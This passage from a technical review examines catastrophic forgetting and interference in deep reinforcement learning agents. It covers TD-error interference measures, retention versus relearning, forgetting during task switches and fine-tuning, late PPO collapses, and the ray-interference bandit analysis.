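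- *Breakout.* The effects were unpredictable, with strong interference between some segments. Training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse, which is the direction that matters for forgetting.

So the games with strong interference were also the ones where a separate network helped. Practice at the frontier would not by itself explain that match, which makes interference a more convincing explanation for the copied agents' results. Still, the evidence comes from four games that the researchers picked by hand.

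These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Bengio and colleagues, who found that with fixed targets an update usually improved the estimates for nearby moments. They only checked moments up to 30 steps away, and two segments of Montezuma's Revenge can be much further apart than that. An update may well improve the estimates for nearby moments while making those for distant parts of the game worse.

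The matrix has two weaknesses as a measure of forgetting. TD error can rise without changing which action the agent prefers, so the agent may play as well as before. Training on a single segment is also an extreme condition, and the results would matter little if ordinary training always mixed the segments evenly.

### Which parts of the game the buffer supplied

Ordinary training did not mix the game's segments evenly. Fedus and colleagues recorded how often each of the first five segments of Montezuma's Revenge appeared in Rainbow's training batches. At first nearly everything came from the opening segment, because the agent had discovered nothing else. The later segments then appeared one after another. For a while the batches contained all five, and then they came almost entirely from the last. Once the agent had discovered all the segments, the mix swung back and forth between them.

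Part of the cause is prioritised replay, a component of Rainbow that draws steps with large TD errors more often than others. Steps from new areas of a game tend to have large errors, so the agent draws steps from old areas less often. Prioritised replay may also cause the swings, because as the values for an early segment deteriorate, its errors grow and the agent starts to draw it again.

Drawing steps evenly from the replay buffer would not fully solve this. An agent that has just reached a new area often stays there for a while without making progress, so the buffer fills with experience from that area. DQN draws its steps evenly, yet copies of DQN agents still improved on the originals by a median of 17%. Replay therefore does not guarantee the thorough mixing of old and new experience that earlier research had recommended to counter forgetting.

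### Measuring interference while the agent learns

To build the matrix, a researcher has to divide the game into parts and run separate training tests. Vincent Liu, Martha White and colleagues wanted a number they could track throughout training.

*Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* introduces a small test case called Two-Rooms. In one room the agent should go up and to the right, and in the other down and to the left. It always knows its position and which room it is in, so the task is unambiguous. DQN agents trained for 10,000 steps in the first room, which was enough for a near-optimal policy, and then for 70,000 steps in the second. When they returned to the first room, one never recovered its best policy, and another learnt more slowly than it had from scratch. An agent whose features kept the two rooms entirely separate had neither problem.

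The same paper defines interference through the agent's actual results. Write π_t for the policy before an update and π_{t+1} for the policy after it. The interference is the average fall in true value:

$$\text{EI}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q^{\pi_t}(s,a) - Q^{\pi_{t+1}}(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here Q with a policy as its superscript is the policy's actual return from that state and action, not the network's estimate. A positive number means the update made the agent worse. Most updates have small effects in both directions, so a plain average over time could be near zero even for a very unstable agent. The researchers therefore averaged only the worst 10% of updates. Across many DQN agents in Two-Rooms and Cart-pole (a task in which the agent balances a pole), those with more interference tended to have lower returns, learn more slowly and hold a good policy for less time.

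They also found that updates to the last layer caused much more interference than updates to the inner layers. Schaul and colleagues saw far less churn when they trained only the last layer, but churn includes many harmless changes of action, while interference is measured here as lost return.

Estimating true returns after every update takes a huge number of trial episodes, so the researchers looked for a cheaper substitute. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* uses TD errors. After each update, the program takes N stored steps and computes

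$$I_t = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\delta_i(\theta_{t+1})^2 - \delta_i(\theta_t)^2\right]\right)$$

where δ_i(θ) is the TD error on step i with weights θ. If the average squared error rises from 0.40 to 0.46, the interference is 0.06. If it falls, the interference is zero. Chance in the rewards or the next state adds noise to squared TD errors, but the noise largely cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. It cancels exactly if the environment has no randomness or if a target network keeps the targets fixed. The stored steps come from a separate buffer that samples all past experience about equally, so old situations still count.

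Averaging over the steps can hide interference. Suppose an update raises the squared error by 0.5 on each of 100 steps at the start of a game and lowers it by 0.1 on each of 900 later steps. The average change is −0.04, so the measure records no interference, despite the large increase in error at the start. The segment-by-segment matrix would show that increase.

To see whether the measure predicts real losses, the researchers compared it with performance degradation, which is the gap between the best average return so far and the current one:

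$$D_k = \max_{i \le k} J(\pi_i) - J(\pi_{k+1})$$

J is the average return over 50 test episodes. An agent that once averaged 480 and now averages 300 has a degradation of 180. For both quantities, the final figure is the average over the worst 10% of training stages, because a few bad stages can badly damage an otherwise stable agent.

The agents used Deep Q-iteration, a version of DQN that keeps its data-collection policy fixed for 100, 200 or 400 steps at a time. The researchers varied the length of these stages, the buffer size and the network width, giving 360 runs with a target network and 360 without, across Cart-pole and Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum). With target networks, interference and degradation correlated strongly. Without them, the measure was less useful because many agents learnt so badly that they had little to forget. Wider networks tended to show more interference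 and more degradation.

This correlation does not prove that interference caused the losses. A small buffer, for example, could increase interference and also harm performance in some other way. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for exploration or for the mix of data in the buffer. A further experiment partly addressed this problem by starting with agents that had already learnt from recorded data. As these agents continued to train online in four simple tasks, higher interference again went with larger losses, though there were several extreme outliers.

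The two papers also report conflicting results for target networks. The earlier paper found that they increased interference in one task, Cart-pole, but the later paper found that they reduced it there. The later paper used a different definition of interference and a different algorithm, so it is hard to say which change reversed the result.

### Training an agent to interfere less

A stronger test is to reduce interference directly and see whether performance becomes more stable. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* does this with what it calls online-aware algorithms. Ordinary training looks for weights with a small error now. An online-aware algorithm looks for weights that will still have a small error after several more updates:

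$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_B\left[L_B\left(U_B^n(\theta)\right)\right]$$

U is one ordinary update, n is the number of updates to look ahead, and L is the average squared TD error on a set of stored steps B. The version that worked best uses a method called Reptile. From the current weights θ, the program makes 5, 10 or 20 trial updates on different random batches and arrives at new weights θ_n. It then moves the real weights only part of the way there:

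$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,(\theta_n - \theta)$$

Repeating this tends to align the gradients of different batches, so an update for one batch also helps the others.

Without target networks, the method greatly reduced interference and degradation on Cart-pole and Acrobot, and returns improved. Batches 10 to 40 times larger did not achieve this, and in two cases they increased interference. Adding a direct reward for aligned gradients to the training objective also worked less well than the method. With target networks, there was less interference and degradation to reduce, and the method still helped clearly in Cart-pole but only slightly in Acrobot.

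This makes it more likely that interference helps cause instability, because the same change reduced interference and made the agents more stable. But the method also changes how the network learns in general, so some of the benefit could have another cause. Both tasks are very small compared with Atari games.

Averaging over seeds hid instability here too. The mean learning curve for ordinary Deep Q-iteration looked normal, but individual runs rose and fell sharply.

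### Retention and relearning

Psychologists have long used two other measures of forgetting. Retention is how well a learner does on an old task after mastering a new one. Relearning is how much faster the learner masters the old task the second time than the first. McCloskey and Cohen measured retention, while the quick recovery French described is an example of relearning.

Ashley (2020), in *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether the two measures agree. A small network learnt to tell handwritten ones from twos, then threes from fours, and then went through both tasks again. It moved to the next task once its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps. Ashley repeated the experiment with four common optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the current gradient, and SGD with momentum also carries over part of earlier steps. RMSProp scales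 each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, and Adam combines this scaling with momentum.

The thesis also includes two reinforcement learning tasks, Acrobot and Mountain Car. These have no separate phases and no clear point of mastery, so the retention and relearning measures do not apply. Ashley instead used pairwise interference, the average change in error on one state after an update on another. Like the TD-error measure above, it compares error before and after an update.

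| Optimiser | Retention: accuracy on the old task | Relearning: speed-up the second time | Final pairwise interference, Mountain Car | Final pairwise interference, Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 7.7% | 3.43× | 170.8 | −463.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 1.8% | 1.18× | −80.1 | −562.9 |
| RMSProp | 26.4% | 1.80× | 10.3 | −74.1 |
| Adam | 2.0% | 0.67× | −84.3 | −64.5 |

Higher numbers are better for retention and relearning, and lower numbers are better for interference. RMSProp retained the most but plain SGD relearnt fastest, so the best optimiser depends on the measure. The rankings also differ between the reinforcement learning tasks. SGD comes last in Mountain Car but second in Acrobot, while Adam ties with momentum for first in Mountain Car but is one of the two worst in Acrobot.

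Relearning speed can also reveal knowledge that a retention test misses. In a separate run of the experiment with SGD, accuracy on ones and twos fell to 8% after the network had learnt threes and fours. Yet the network needed only 49 steps to relearn ones and twos, compared with 117 the first time. When Ashley kept alternating the tasks, relearning took even fewer steps, 27 and then 21. With Adam, relearning took longer than the first time, 136 steps compared with 83, which looks more like plasticity loss than simple forgetting.

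Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) added a similar test with pictures of clothing in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* Retention was below 0.1% for all four optimisers, which made it useless for comparing them. The optimisers still differed in relearning, in much the same order as before.

They also tested activation overlap, which measures how strongly two inputs activate the same units. Robert French had argued in 1991 that this overlap causes forgetting. But RMSProp had the second-highest overlap on the handwritten digits and the best retention, so overlap alone can't be the cause. Forgetting also depends on the errors, according to the inner-product rule.

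Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting both retention and relearning where possible, and pairwise interference for a single reinforcement learning task. They also advise using SGD instead of Adam where forgetting is likely. The advice about measures has better support than the advice about optimisers, because the optimiser rankings changed so much from test to test. In Two-Rooms, the DQN agent with RMSProp never recovered its old policy, while the one with Adam recovered slowly. But on the handwritten digits, RMSProp relearnt much faster than Adam.

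Performance measures can also miss forgetting because learning something new can improve an old skill as well as damage it, an effect called backward transfer. If new learning adds ten points to the score on an old task and lost knowledge removes ten, the score stays the same and the forgetting goes undetected. Sanati and colleagues therefore want to separate the loss of old information from the effect of new information. They also argue that a change in the learner's predictions is not enough to show forgetting, because good evidence should change them. They prove that an ideal learner using exact Bayesian inference can adapt without forgetting.

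There is no standard measure of forgetting yet for an agent that is improving its own policy. In their reinforcement learning tests, Ashley and colleagues used an agent that followed a fixed policy and only had to predict its value. They call measuring forgetting in agents that also choose their actions an open problem. Performance degradation can be measured in such agents, but it also rises when an agent temporarily gives up reward to explore, even if its value estimates are as good as before.

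## When during training does forgetting appear?

Within a single game, an agent may begin to forget how to play an early segment whenever data from newer segments replaces data from that segment in the training batches. Nobody knows in advance when that will happen. Researchers do know when training switches from one task to another, so they can plot the score on the old task after the switch and see how long the skill lasts.

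### At a change of task

Nolle and colleagues trained their simulated cars on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. The tasks differed only in the angle of the spaces, which were perpendicular in the first task, turned by 25° and then 50° in the next two, and parallel in the last. They compared PPO with two other agents. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy method with a replay buffer, which here held the latest million steps. Drama learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to each action, and then trains a PPO agent on experience that the model generates.

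When training moved on to the 25° spaces, PPO and Drama got better at the new task and rapidly lost their skill at perpendicular parking. SAC kept that skill until about step 1.25 million because its buffer still held examples of perpendicular parking. These made up half of the full buffer at step 1 million, a quarter at step 1.25 million and none by step 1.5 million. SAC therefore began to forget while it still had some old examples to train on.

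Drama's world model did not prevent forgetting. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the world model may learn dynamics that hold for every parking angle, but that the policy trained inside it still fits only one task.

The networks had room for all four skills. When the program picked one of the four tasks at random for each episode, the agents reached about the same success rates as agents trained on a single task. The order of the data must therefore have caused the loss. Reversing the order, so that training began with parallel parking, again led PPO and Drama to forget after the switches. It also left the agents worse at the later tasks than agents trained on those tasks alone. Early training had made later learning harder, which is different from forgetting because the agents had never been good at those tasks.

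### A forgetting score for sequences of tasks

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, define the forgetting on task i as

$$F_i = p_i(i\Delta) - p_i(T)$$

Here p_i(t) is the success rate on task i at step t, Δ is the number of training steps per task, and T is the last step of the whole sequence. The score is the success rate when training on the task ends, minus the success rate at the end of the sequence. Averaging over all tasks gives a score for the agent. Suppose an agent learns four tasks with these results:

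| Task | Success when its training ends | Success at the end of the sequence | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The average is 2.40/4 = 0.60. The final task always scores zero, because no later training can damage it.

Nolle and colleagues instead report backward transfer, which reverses the sign and leaves out the final task. The agent in the table would get −2.40/3 = −0.80. PPO's actual result on the parking tasks was −0.904, so it lost an average of about 90 percentage points on each earlier task. The *Continual World* formula would give 0.904 × 3/4 = 0.678 for the same result. Anyone comparing scores between papers has to check which formula each uses.

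Both versions compare only two moments, so they don't show when a loss happened, and they count a skill as fully kept if the agent loses it and regains it before the end. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a finer measure, which compares the return on an old task before and after training on a specific later task. For SAC, this measure would show almost no loss of perpendicular parking during the second task and a large loss during the third. *CORA* (2021), another benchmark, also plots performance on every task at regular intervals throughout training, which shows directly when a loss happens.

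### Does a bigger difference between tasks cause more forgetting?

Turning the parking spaces by 25° was enough to make PPO forget. The evidence doesn't support a simple rule that larger changes cause more forgetting.

Graham tested the idea with tabular agents that had to cross a network of junctions in as few steps as possible. After learning one network, each agent trained on a second, which Graham made by shifting the points that generated the first. The agent then returned to the first network, and Graham measured how much its path length had changed. Over a hundred trials, forgetting varied widely, and the similarity of the networks had no statistically significant effect of its own.

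This is weak evidence against a link. Graham took the absolute value of the change, so an agent that had become better at the first network also counted as having forgotten. The similarity measure was also indirect, because it compared positions and areas on the map, but only the connections between junctions mattered to the agent.

Other research suggests that forgetting is worst when tasks are moderately similar. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Lee and colleagues that found this pattern. Evron and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 for linear regression, provided that the model is trained on each task only once.

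The earlier example with two states shows how such a peak can arise. State A has the features (1, 0), the weights start at (1, 0), and the weights (1, −3) are correct for both states. Now let B's features be (c, √(1 − c²)), so that c is the overlap between the states. Training on B until its value is correct changes A's value by

$$-3\,c\,\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

A's value falls the most, by 1.50, when the overlap is about 0.71. With an overlap of 0.1 it falls by only 0.30, because the update on B hardly affects it. With an overlap of 0.99 it falls by 0.42, because B's value was already nearly right and needed little correction.

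This pattern has exceptions. Evron and colleagues found that highly similar tasks cause the most forgetting when the learner keeps returning to the same tasks. Their later work suggests that the peak may depend on the model having far more weights than it needs. In smaller models, forgetting grew as the tasks became more different.

### At the start of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a network further on a new task after it has already learnt something useful. The agent can forget even if the new task stays fixed. Wołczyk and colleagues divide the task's states into two groups, CLOSE and FAR. The agent visits CLOSE states from the beginning, but can reach FAR states only by getting through the CLOSE ones. An agent that starts with good skills for FAR can lose them while it trains on CLOSE.

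This can happen in two situations. In a state coverage gap, the earlier training covered mainly FAR states, so the agent has to learn the first part of the task from scratch. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent has learnt a slightly flawed copy of a good policy for the whole task. Small mistakes early in each episode then keep it from reaching FAR states, even though it could handle them.

A toy task called AppleRetrieval is simple enough to work through by hand. An agent must walk right along a line to fetch an apple and then walk left to bring it home. It has already learnt the journey home. Its only observation, o, is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and its probability of moving right is

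$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w\,o + b)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and w and b are the two weights. Take c = 1. If earlier training ended at w = −3 and b = 0, the agent moves right 5% of the time on the way home and 95% of the time on the way out, so it can already do both. But w = 0 and b = −3 would have served just as well for the journey home, and these weights make the agent move right only 5% of the time on the way out too. To fetch the apple it has to raise b, and every increase makes it more likely to turn the wrong way on the journey home. At first it almost never reaches the apple, so it gets no experience of the return journey to correct the damage.

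The experiments matched this account. Forgetting grew with the distance to the apple. It also grew when c was small, which pushed the earlier training towards solutions that relied on b.

### NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels every time, so an agent has to learn general skills. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network trained on 115 billion steps of play to imitate AutoAscend, a program with hand-written rules. The network scored just over 5,000 points, the best result for a neural network in this version of the game, but unlike AutoAscend it rarely left the first level. This kind of difference between a network and the program it imitates is called an imperfect cloning gap.

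Ordinary fine-tuning with a form of PPO lowered the score, and the agent never recovered. The researchers then added penalties for drifting from the pre-trained policy. Kickstarting, which penalises the KL divergence between the new and pre-trained policies in the states the agent currently visits, raised the score to over 10,000. Behavioural cloning, which applies a similar penalty on states from AutoAscend's recorded games, came second and also beat the old record. A third method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old skill. It did poorly in NetHack, where the score declined after some training.

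The runs with retention methods also trained without the entropy bonus, a term in the PPO objective that rewards random behaviour. This bonus could by itself degrade a pre-trained policy, so the retention penalties may not account for the whole gain.

To find out what the agents had lost, the researchers tested them on levels they seldom reached on their own. For each level, they saved 200 games played by AutoAscend at the point where it first entered that level, and the fine-tuned agent took over from there. On level 4, the agents with kickstarting or behavioural cloning consistently did better than the one with ordinary fine-tuning.

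The second test was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in a branch of the dungeon. Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed this skill. Kickstarting did not preserve it well because its penalty covers only the states that the agent visits, which at first include no Sokoban levels. Behavioural cloning did better because it kept training the agent on recorded games that included correct solutions. The puzzle brings no immediate reward, so training for short-term reward does little to preserve the skill, even though solving the puzzle unlocks equipment that is crucial later.

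In an experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, forgetting appeared during a state coverage gap, a period when the agent did not visit the states it had been trained on. The researchers trained an agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room. Throughout fine-tuning, they also placed it directly in Room 7 and recorded how often it won a coin, picked up a new item or left by a different exit. With ordinary fine-tuning, this success rate dropped considerably while the agent was still learning the earlier rooms. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 in normal play, but never returned to its original level. With behavioural cloning or elastic weight consolidation, the success rate stayed close to its original level throughout.

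### Why the average return misses the loss

An average return weights each part of a game by how often the agent reaches it. Suppose an agent reaches the second half of a game in 1% of episodes and scores 1,000 points there. If it forgets how to play that half and scores nothing there, its average return falls by 10 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Once the agent reaches the second half in 50% of episodes, the same forgetting lowers the average by 500 points.

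Even then, the learning curve may not fall. As the agent gets better at the first half, its average return may keep rising, but more slowly than if it had kept the old skill. In Montezuma's Revenge, the curves for ordinary fine-tuning and behavioural cloning separated at around 20 million steps, when the agents began to enter Room 7. Someone who looked only at returns would think the problem began then, although the direct tests had shown it much earlier.

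By the time an agent returns to the lost states, it may have little of the old skill left. Wołczyk and colleagues tracked this in a four-stage robot task whose last two stages the agent could already do. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the agent still gave a high probability to some of the right actions in the final stage, but its success rate there had dropped to zero. After 500,000 steps, the probabilities of the right actions had collapsed along all of the expert's recorded paths. The agent later relearnt the stage slowly and ended up with a different policy, unlike the networks French described, which could recover old items quickly. Larger networks also forgot, and forgetting was worse when the agent had more to learn before it reached the familiar stages.

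Ordinary fine-tuning in this task was practically no better than training from scratch. With a behavioural cloning penalty, the agent completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Such penalties can also do harm, as Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that has to stay close to a poor policy can't improve on it.

### Late in long runs

An agent can also lose a skill long after learning it, even without a new task or an unexplored part of the game to explain the loss. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", walk forwards. With constant floor friction, the ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, and it had not recovered when training ended at 50 million. These results are averages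 over 30 runs, so a few unlucky seeds can't explain them.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found similar collapses in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks. The collapse came earlier when PPO made more passes over each batch before collecting new data, but it also occurred with fewer passes if training lasted long enough.

The collapsed policies all chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Nearly all the units in the last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input, so the output depended only on a constant term. The network that estimated values often remained in better condition, so the collapse did not begin there.

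Large weights seem to be part of the problem. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) tests a remedy that resets any weight outside a fixed range to the nearest limit. The range is a multiple of the range of the starting weights. In a layer with 64 inputs per unit, for example, the starting weights might lie between −0.125 and 0.125, and a multiple of two would cap them at ±0.25. Across 30 runs, PPO with clipping kept improving on robot tasks where ordinary PPO declined. The results leave out tasks where ordinary PPO did not collapse, so they do not show how clipping affects runs that were already stable.

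In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (November 2026), Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues extend this to far longer training. They trained PPO in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics puzzles. When they continued training from 2 billion to 5 billion steps, the ordinary agent's return fell and its weights kept growing. A second agent combined weight clipping with a value network that predicts a distribution over ranges of values instead of a single number. Its share of solved puzzles held steady and its return kept rising. The program that chose the puzzles favoured those where the agent's value estimates had been too low, so the training data depended on the agent's state. A decline in Kinetix may therefore partly reflect a change in the puzzles, which could not happen with the ant because its task was fixed.

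### Is a late collapse forgetting?

The ant's failure counts as forgetting by outcome, because later learning destroyed performance that the agent had already reached. But it looks different from the losses in the parking study, where PPO forgot perpendicular parking when it stopped practising it. The ant began every episode in the same standard position and failed at the task it was still training on. New updates should be able to repair interference between two otherwise healthy states, as they did in the two-state example.

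Plasticity loss explains why the agent fails to recover. Moalla and colleagues copied the network at different points in training and measured how well each copy could learn arbitrary targets. This ability dropped sharply around the collapse. But plasticity loss alone cannot explain the collapse. An ant that had only stopped learning would keep walking as well as before, so some updates must have made its policy worse.

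Increasingly large policy steps are a likely cause. As with churn, updates for other states can push an action's probability past PPO's clipping limit. Moalla and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a network that has only one working unit left in its last hidden layer. All states then share a single feature, so every update affects all of them, and clipping can fail even for states in the same batch.

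The optimiser can enlarge the steps further. By default, Adam averages the gradients over about 10 updates and divides the result by a measure of their typical size, averaged over about 1,000. If the gradients suddenly become ten times larger, the steps grow to about five times their normal size within ten updates, because the longer average adjusts more slowly. Moalla and colleagues tried clearing both averages after every round of data collection and, separately, shortening the longer one. Both changes improved the network's features in Atari games, but neither prevented collapse. Dohare and colleagues found that a specially tuned Adam made the ant's failure less severe but did not prevent it.

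Interference is still part of this explanation, because it grows as the features of different states become more alike. Moalla and colleagues tested the role of the features by penalizing how far the inputs to the last hidden layer's units move between one policy and the next. With this penalty, they no longer saw collapses in the games Phoenix and Name This Game, so damage to the features is probably a cause of the collapse and not just a symptom. The late collapse is therefore best understood as extreme interference combined with a loss of plasticity that makes the damage permanent.

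Weight clipping does not help separate the causes, because it limits the weights, the policy steps and the number of saturated units (those stuck near their maximum or minimum output) all at once. Obando-Ceron and colleagues had the same problem when they trained agents on small puzzles, then medium ones, then small ones again. In the final phase, the ordinary agent lost much of its skill at medium puzzles, while the stabilised agent kept more of it. Both had the same access to old puzzles, so extra practice does not explain the difference. But they tracked performance only on the medium puzzles, and they state that this test cannot distinguish forgetting, interference and plasticity loss.

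### Signs that appear before the average return falls

Several measurements can reveal problems while the learning curve still looks normal. One is the feature rank, the number of independent directions a network uses to tell states apart. Moalla and colleagues measure it as the smallest number of directions that captures 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer.

| Sign | What researchers saw | Limits as a warning |
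|---|---|---|
| Larger inputs to the units of the last hidden layer | Moalla and colleagues saw a steady rise from early in training | The rise occurred in every game and robot task, including those without a collapse |
| Falling feature rank | It fell in five of six Atari games, and very low values accompanied collapse | Only three of those six games collapsed |
| Growing KL divergence between successive policies | Elsayed and colleagues saw it increase in runs that declined | They showed only tasks with a collapse, so the rate of false alarms is unknown |
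| Action probabilities far outside the clipping range | Moalla and colleagues saw extreme cases around the collapse | It gives little advance warning |
| Value estimates that rank outcomes less accurately | Obando-Ceron and colleagues saw this in the hardest puzzles, where agents did worst | It can also accompany a higher return |
| Lower scores from saved positions or on old tasks | Wołczyk and colleagues saw the drop in Room 7 before the agent returned there | Someone has to choose the right positions in advance |

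Obando-Ceron and colleagues report a case where warning signs were misleading. After 2 billion steps, an agent trained on adaptively chosen puzzles had a higher return than one trained on random puzzles, although its features were more alike and its value estimates ranked outcomes less well. Feature rank can also be misleading, since on small and medium puzzles the stabilised agents ended with a lower rank than the ordinary agents but earned higher returns. A sharp fall in rank during a run is therefore more informative than a low rank.

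Tests from saved positions are the most direct evidence of whether the agent has kept skills it isn't currently using. The internal measurements describe the network's general condition in the states the agent now visits. In those states, its features can be varied and its policy steps modest while it loses what it knew about Room 7.

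## How can interference hold performance on a plateau?

Interference can lower a score, and it can also stop one from rising. Suppose an agent is fairly good at one skill and poor at another. Updates for the better skill may undo progress on the weaker one, and an agent that is poor at a skill collects little experience that would improve it. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) worked out the consequences in *Ray Interference*, the theory that Fedus and colleagues later tested on Atari games. (The name comes from a diagram that looks a little like a ray, the flat fish.)

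### A bandit with two contexts

The theory starts from a bandit, a game that lasts a single move. The agent sees context 1 or 2 and picks action 1 or 2, earning 1 if the action's number matches the context's and 0 otherwise. The game has no bootstrapping, no sequence of states and no randomness in its rewards, so none of these can cause a plateau.

The policy has three weights. The agent uses w₁ only in context 1 and w₂ only in context 2. The third weight, b, is a bias towards action 1 that both contexts share. The probabilities of choosing correctly are

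$$J_1 = \sigma(w_1 + b), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(w_2 - b)$$

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Raising b makes action 1 more likely everywhere, which helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2. The agent's total performance is J = J₁ + J₂, which can reach 2.

The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the gradients with respect to (w₁, w₂, b) are

$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,\,0,\,1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,\,1,\,-1)$$

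Schaul and colleagues define the interference between two components of performance as the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\rho = \frac{\nabla J_1 \cdot \nabla J_2}{\lVert\nabla J_1\rVert\;\lVert\nabla J_2\rVert}$$

Learning one component helps the other when the cosine is positive and hurts it when the cosine is negative. Here the inner product of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) is −1, and both vectors have length √2, so the cosine is ρ = −1/(√2 × √2) = −1/2. The factors J(1 − J) cancel, so the interference doesn't depend on what the agent has learnt so far.

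### The equations of motion

The agent learns by REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. On average, its updates follow the gradient of J₁ + J₂. If the steps are very small, each component changes at a rate equal to the inner product of its own gradient with that total gradient. Let g₁ stand for J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). The rates are then

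$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2$$

$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2g_2^2 - g_1 g_2$$

Time t is the step size multiplied by the number of updates. In each equation, the first term is the benefit of practice in that context, and the second is the damage that the other context's updates do through the shared bias.

Learning stops at four points. At (1, 1), the agent has mastered both contexts, and nearby runs settle there. The point (0, 0) is unstable, so runs move away from it. The other two, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are saddle points, which attract runs along some directions and repel them along others. At (0, 1), the agent is perfect in context 2 and always wrong in context 1, so it never gets a reward in context 1 to learn from. A run won't land exactly on a saddle point, but it may pass close by, where learning is extremely slow.

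### From winner-take-all to a plateau

Take an agent with J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.3. Then g₁ = 0.09 and g₂ = 0.21, and the equations give

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2(0.09)^2 - 0.09 \times 0.21 = -0.0027$$

$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2(0.21)^2 - 0.09 \times 0.21 = +0.0693$$

The agent is unlearning the weaker skill while its total performance rises at a rate of 0.0666, so someone watching only the total would see progress.

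Schaul and colleagues call the dynamics winner-take-all wherever following the full gradient improves one component and none of the others. In the bandit, context 2 wins when 2J₁(1 − J₁) is no larger than J₂(1 − J₂). For small values, this means J₂ is at least twice J₁. A run that starts close to (0, 0), with all directions from that point equally likely, has a 59% chance of being in one of the two winner-take-all regions at the start.

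Solving the equations forward from J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.3 shows how the plateau forms. J₁ falls to about 0.066 by the time J₂ reaches 0.86. By then the agent has little left to learn in context 2, so the damage to context 1 fades and J₁ begins to recover from this lower level. The growth rate of total performance drops from a peak of about 0.097 to about 0.011 before it rises again.

The formal definition of a plateau describes this slow point. The learning dynamics have an ε-plateau where

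$$0 \le \frac{dJ}{dt} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{d^2J}{dt^2} = 0, \qquad \frac{d^3J}{dt^3} > 0$$

A plateau is marked by a point where the learning curve stops flattening and starts to steepen, with a slope of at most ε. A smaller ε means a flatter plateau. In the bandit, these points lie on the parts of the line J₁ + J₂ = 1 towards the two saddle points, where the slope is 2J₁²(1 − J₁)². A slope of 0.00001 means the agent chooses correctly only about 0.2% of the time in its weaker context.

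This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of a plateau because it excludes curves that never steepen again after leveling off. A researcher therefore can't use it to tell whether a run that is still flat has converged.

### Why a plateau needs two ingredients

The bandit's plateaus depend on both interference and what Schaul and colleagues call coupling, which means that how fast the agent learns a skill depends on how well it already performs it. Removing either interference or coupling changes the result.

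Supervised learning removes the coupling. The agent is now told the right action in each context and trains to increase log J₁ + log J₂. The directions of the gradients are the same as before, so the interference is still −1/2, but their sizes differ. The rate for context 1 becomes

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = J_1(1-J_1)(1-2J_1+J_2)$$

and the rate for context 2 is the same with the subscripts swapped. Removing the shared bias instead gets rid of the interference and leaves the coupling in place. Starting from J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.3, the three versions compare as follows:

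| Version of the bandit | Rate of change of J₁ | Rate of change of J₂ |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy, shared bias | −0.0027 | +0.0693 |
| On-policy, no shared bias | +0.0081 | +0.0441 |
| Supervised, shared bias | +0.099 | +0.105 |

The difference comes from the strength of each context's learning signal. Under REINFORCE, the signal is proportional to J(1 − J), which is 0.09 for the weaker skill (J = 0.1) and 0.21 for the stronger one (J = 0.3). Under supervised learning, it is proportional to 1 − J, which is 0.9 and 0.7, so the weaker skill has the stronger signal. REINFORCE has the additional factor of J because an on-policy agent that picks the right action 10% of the time gets the reward for it only 10% of the time. Choosing actions uniformly at random during training also removes the coupling, since the agent then tries the right action equally often regardless of its policy.

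Without the shared bias, the saddle points still exist, but far fewer runs pass near them because nothing pushes the weaker skill towards zero.

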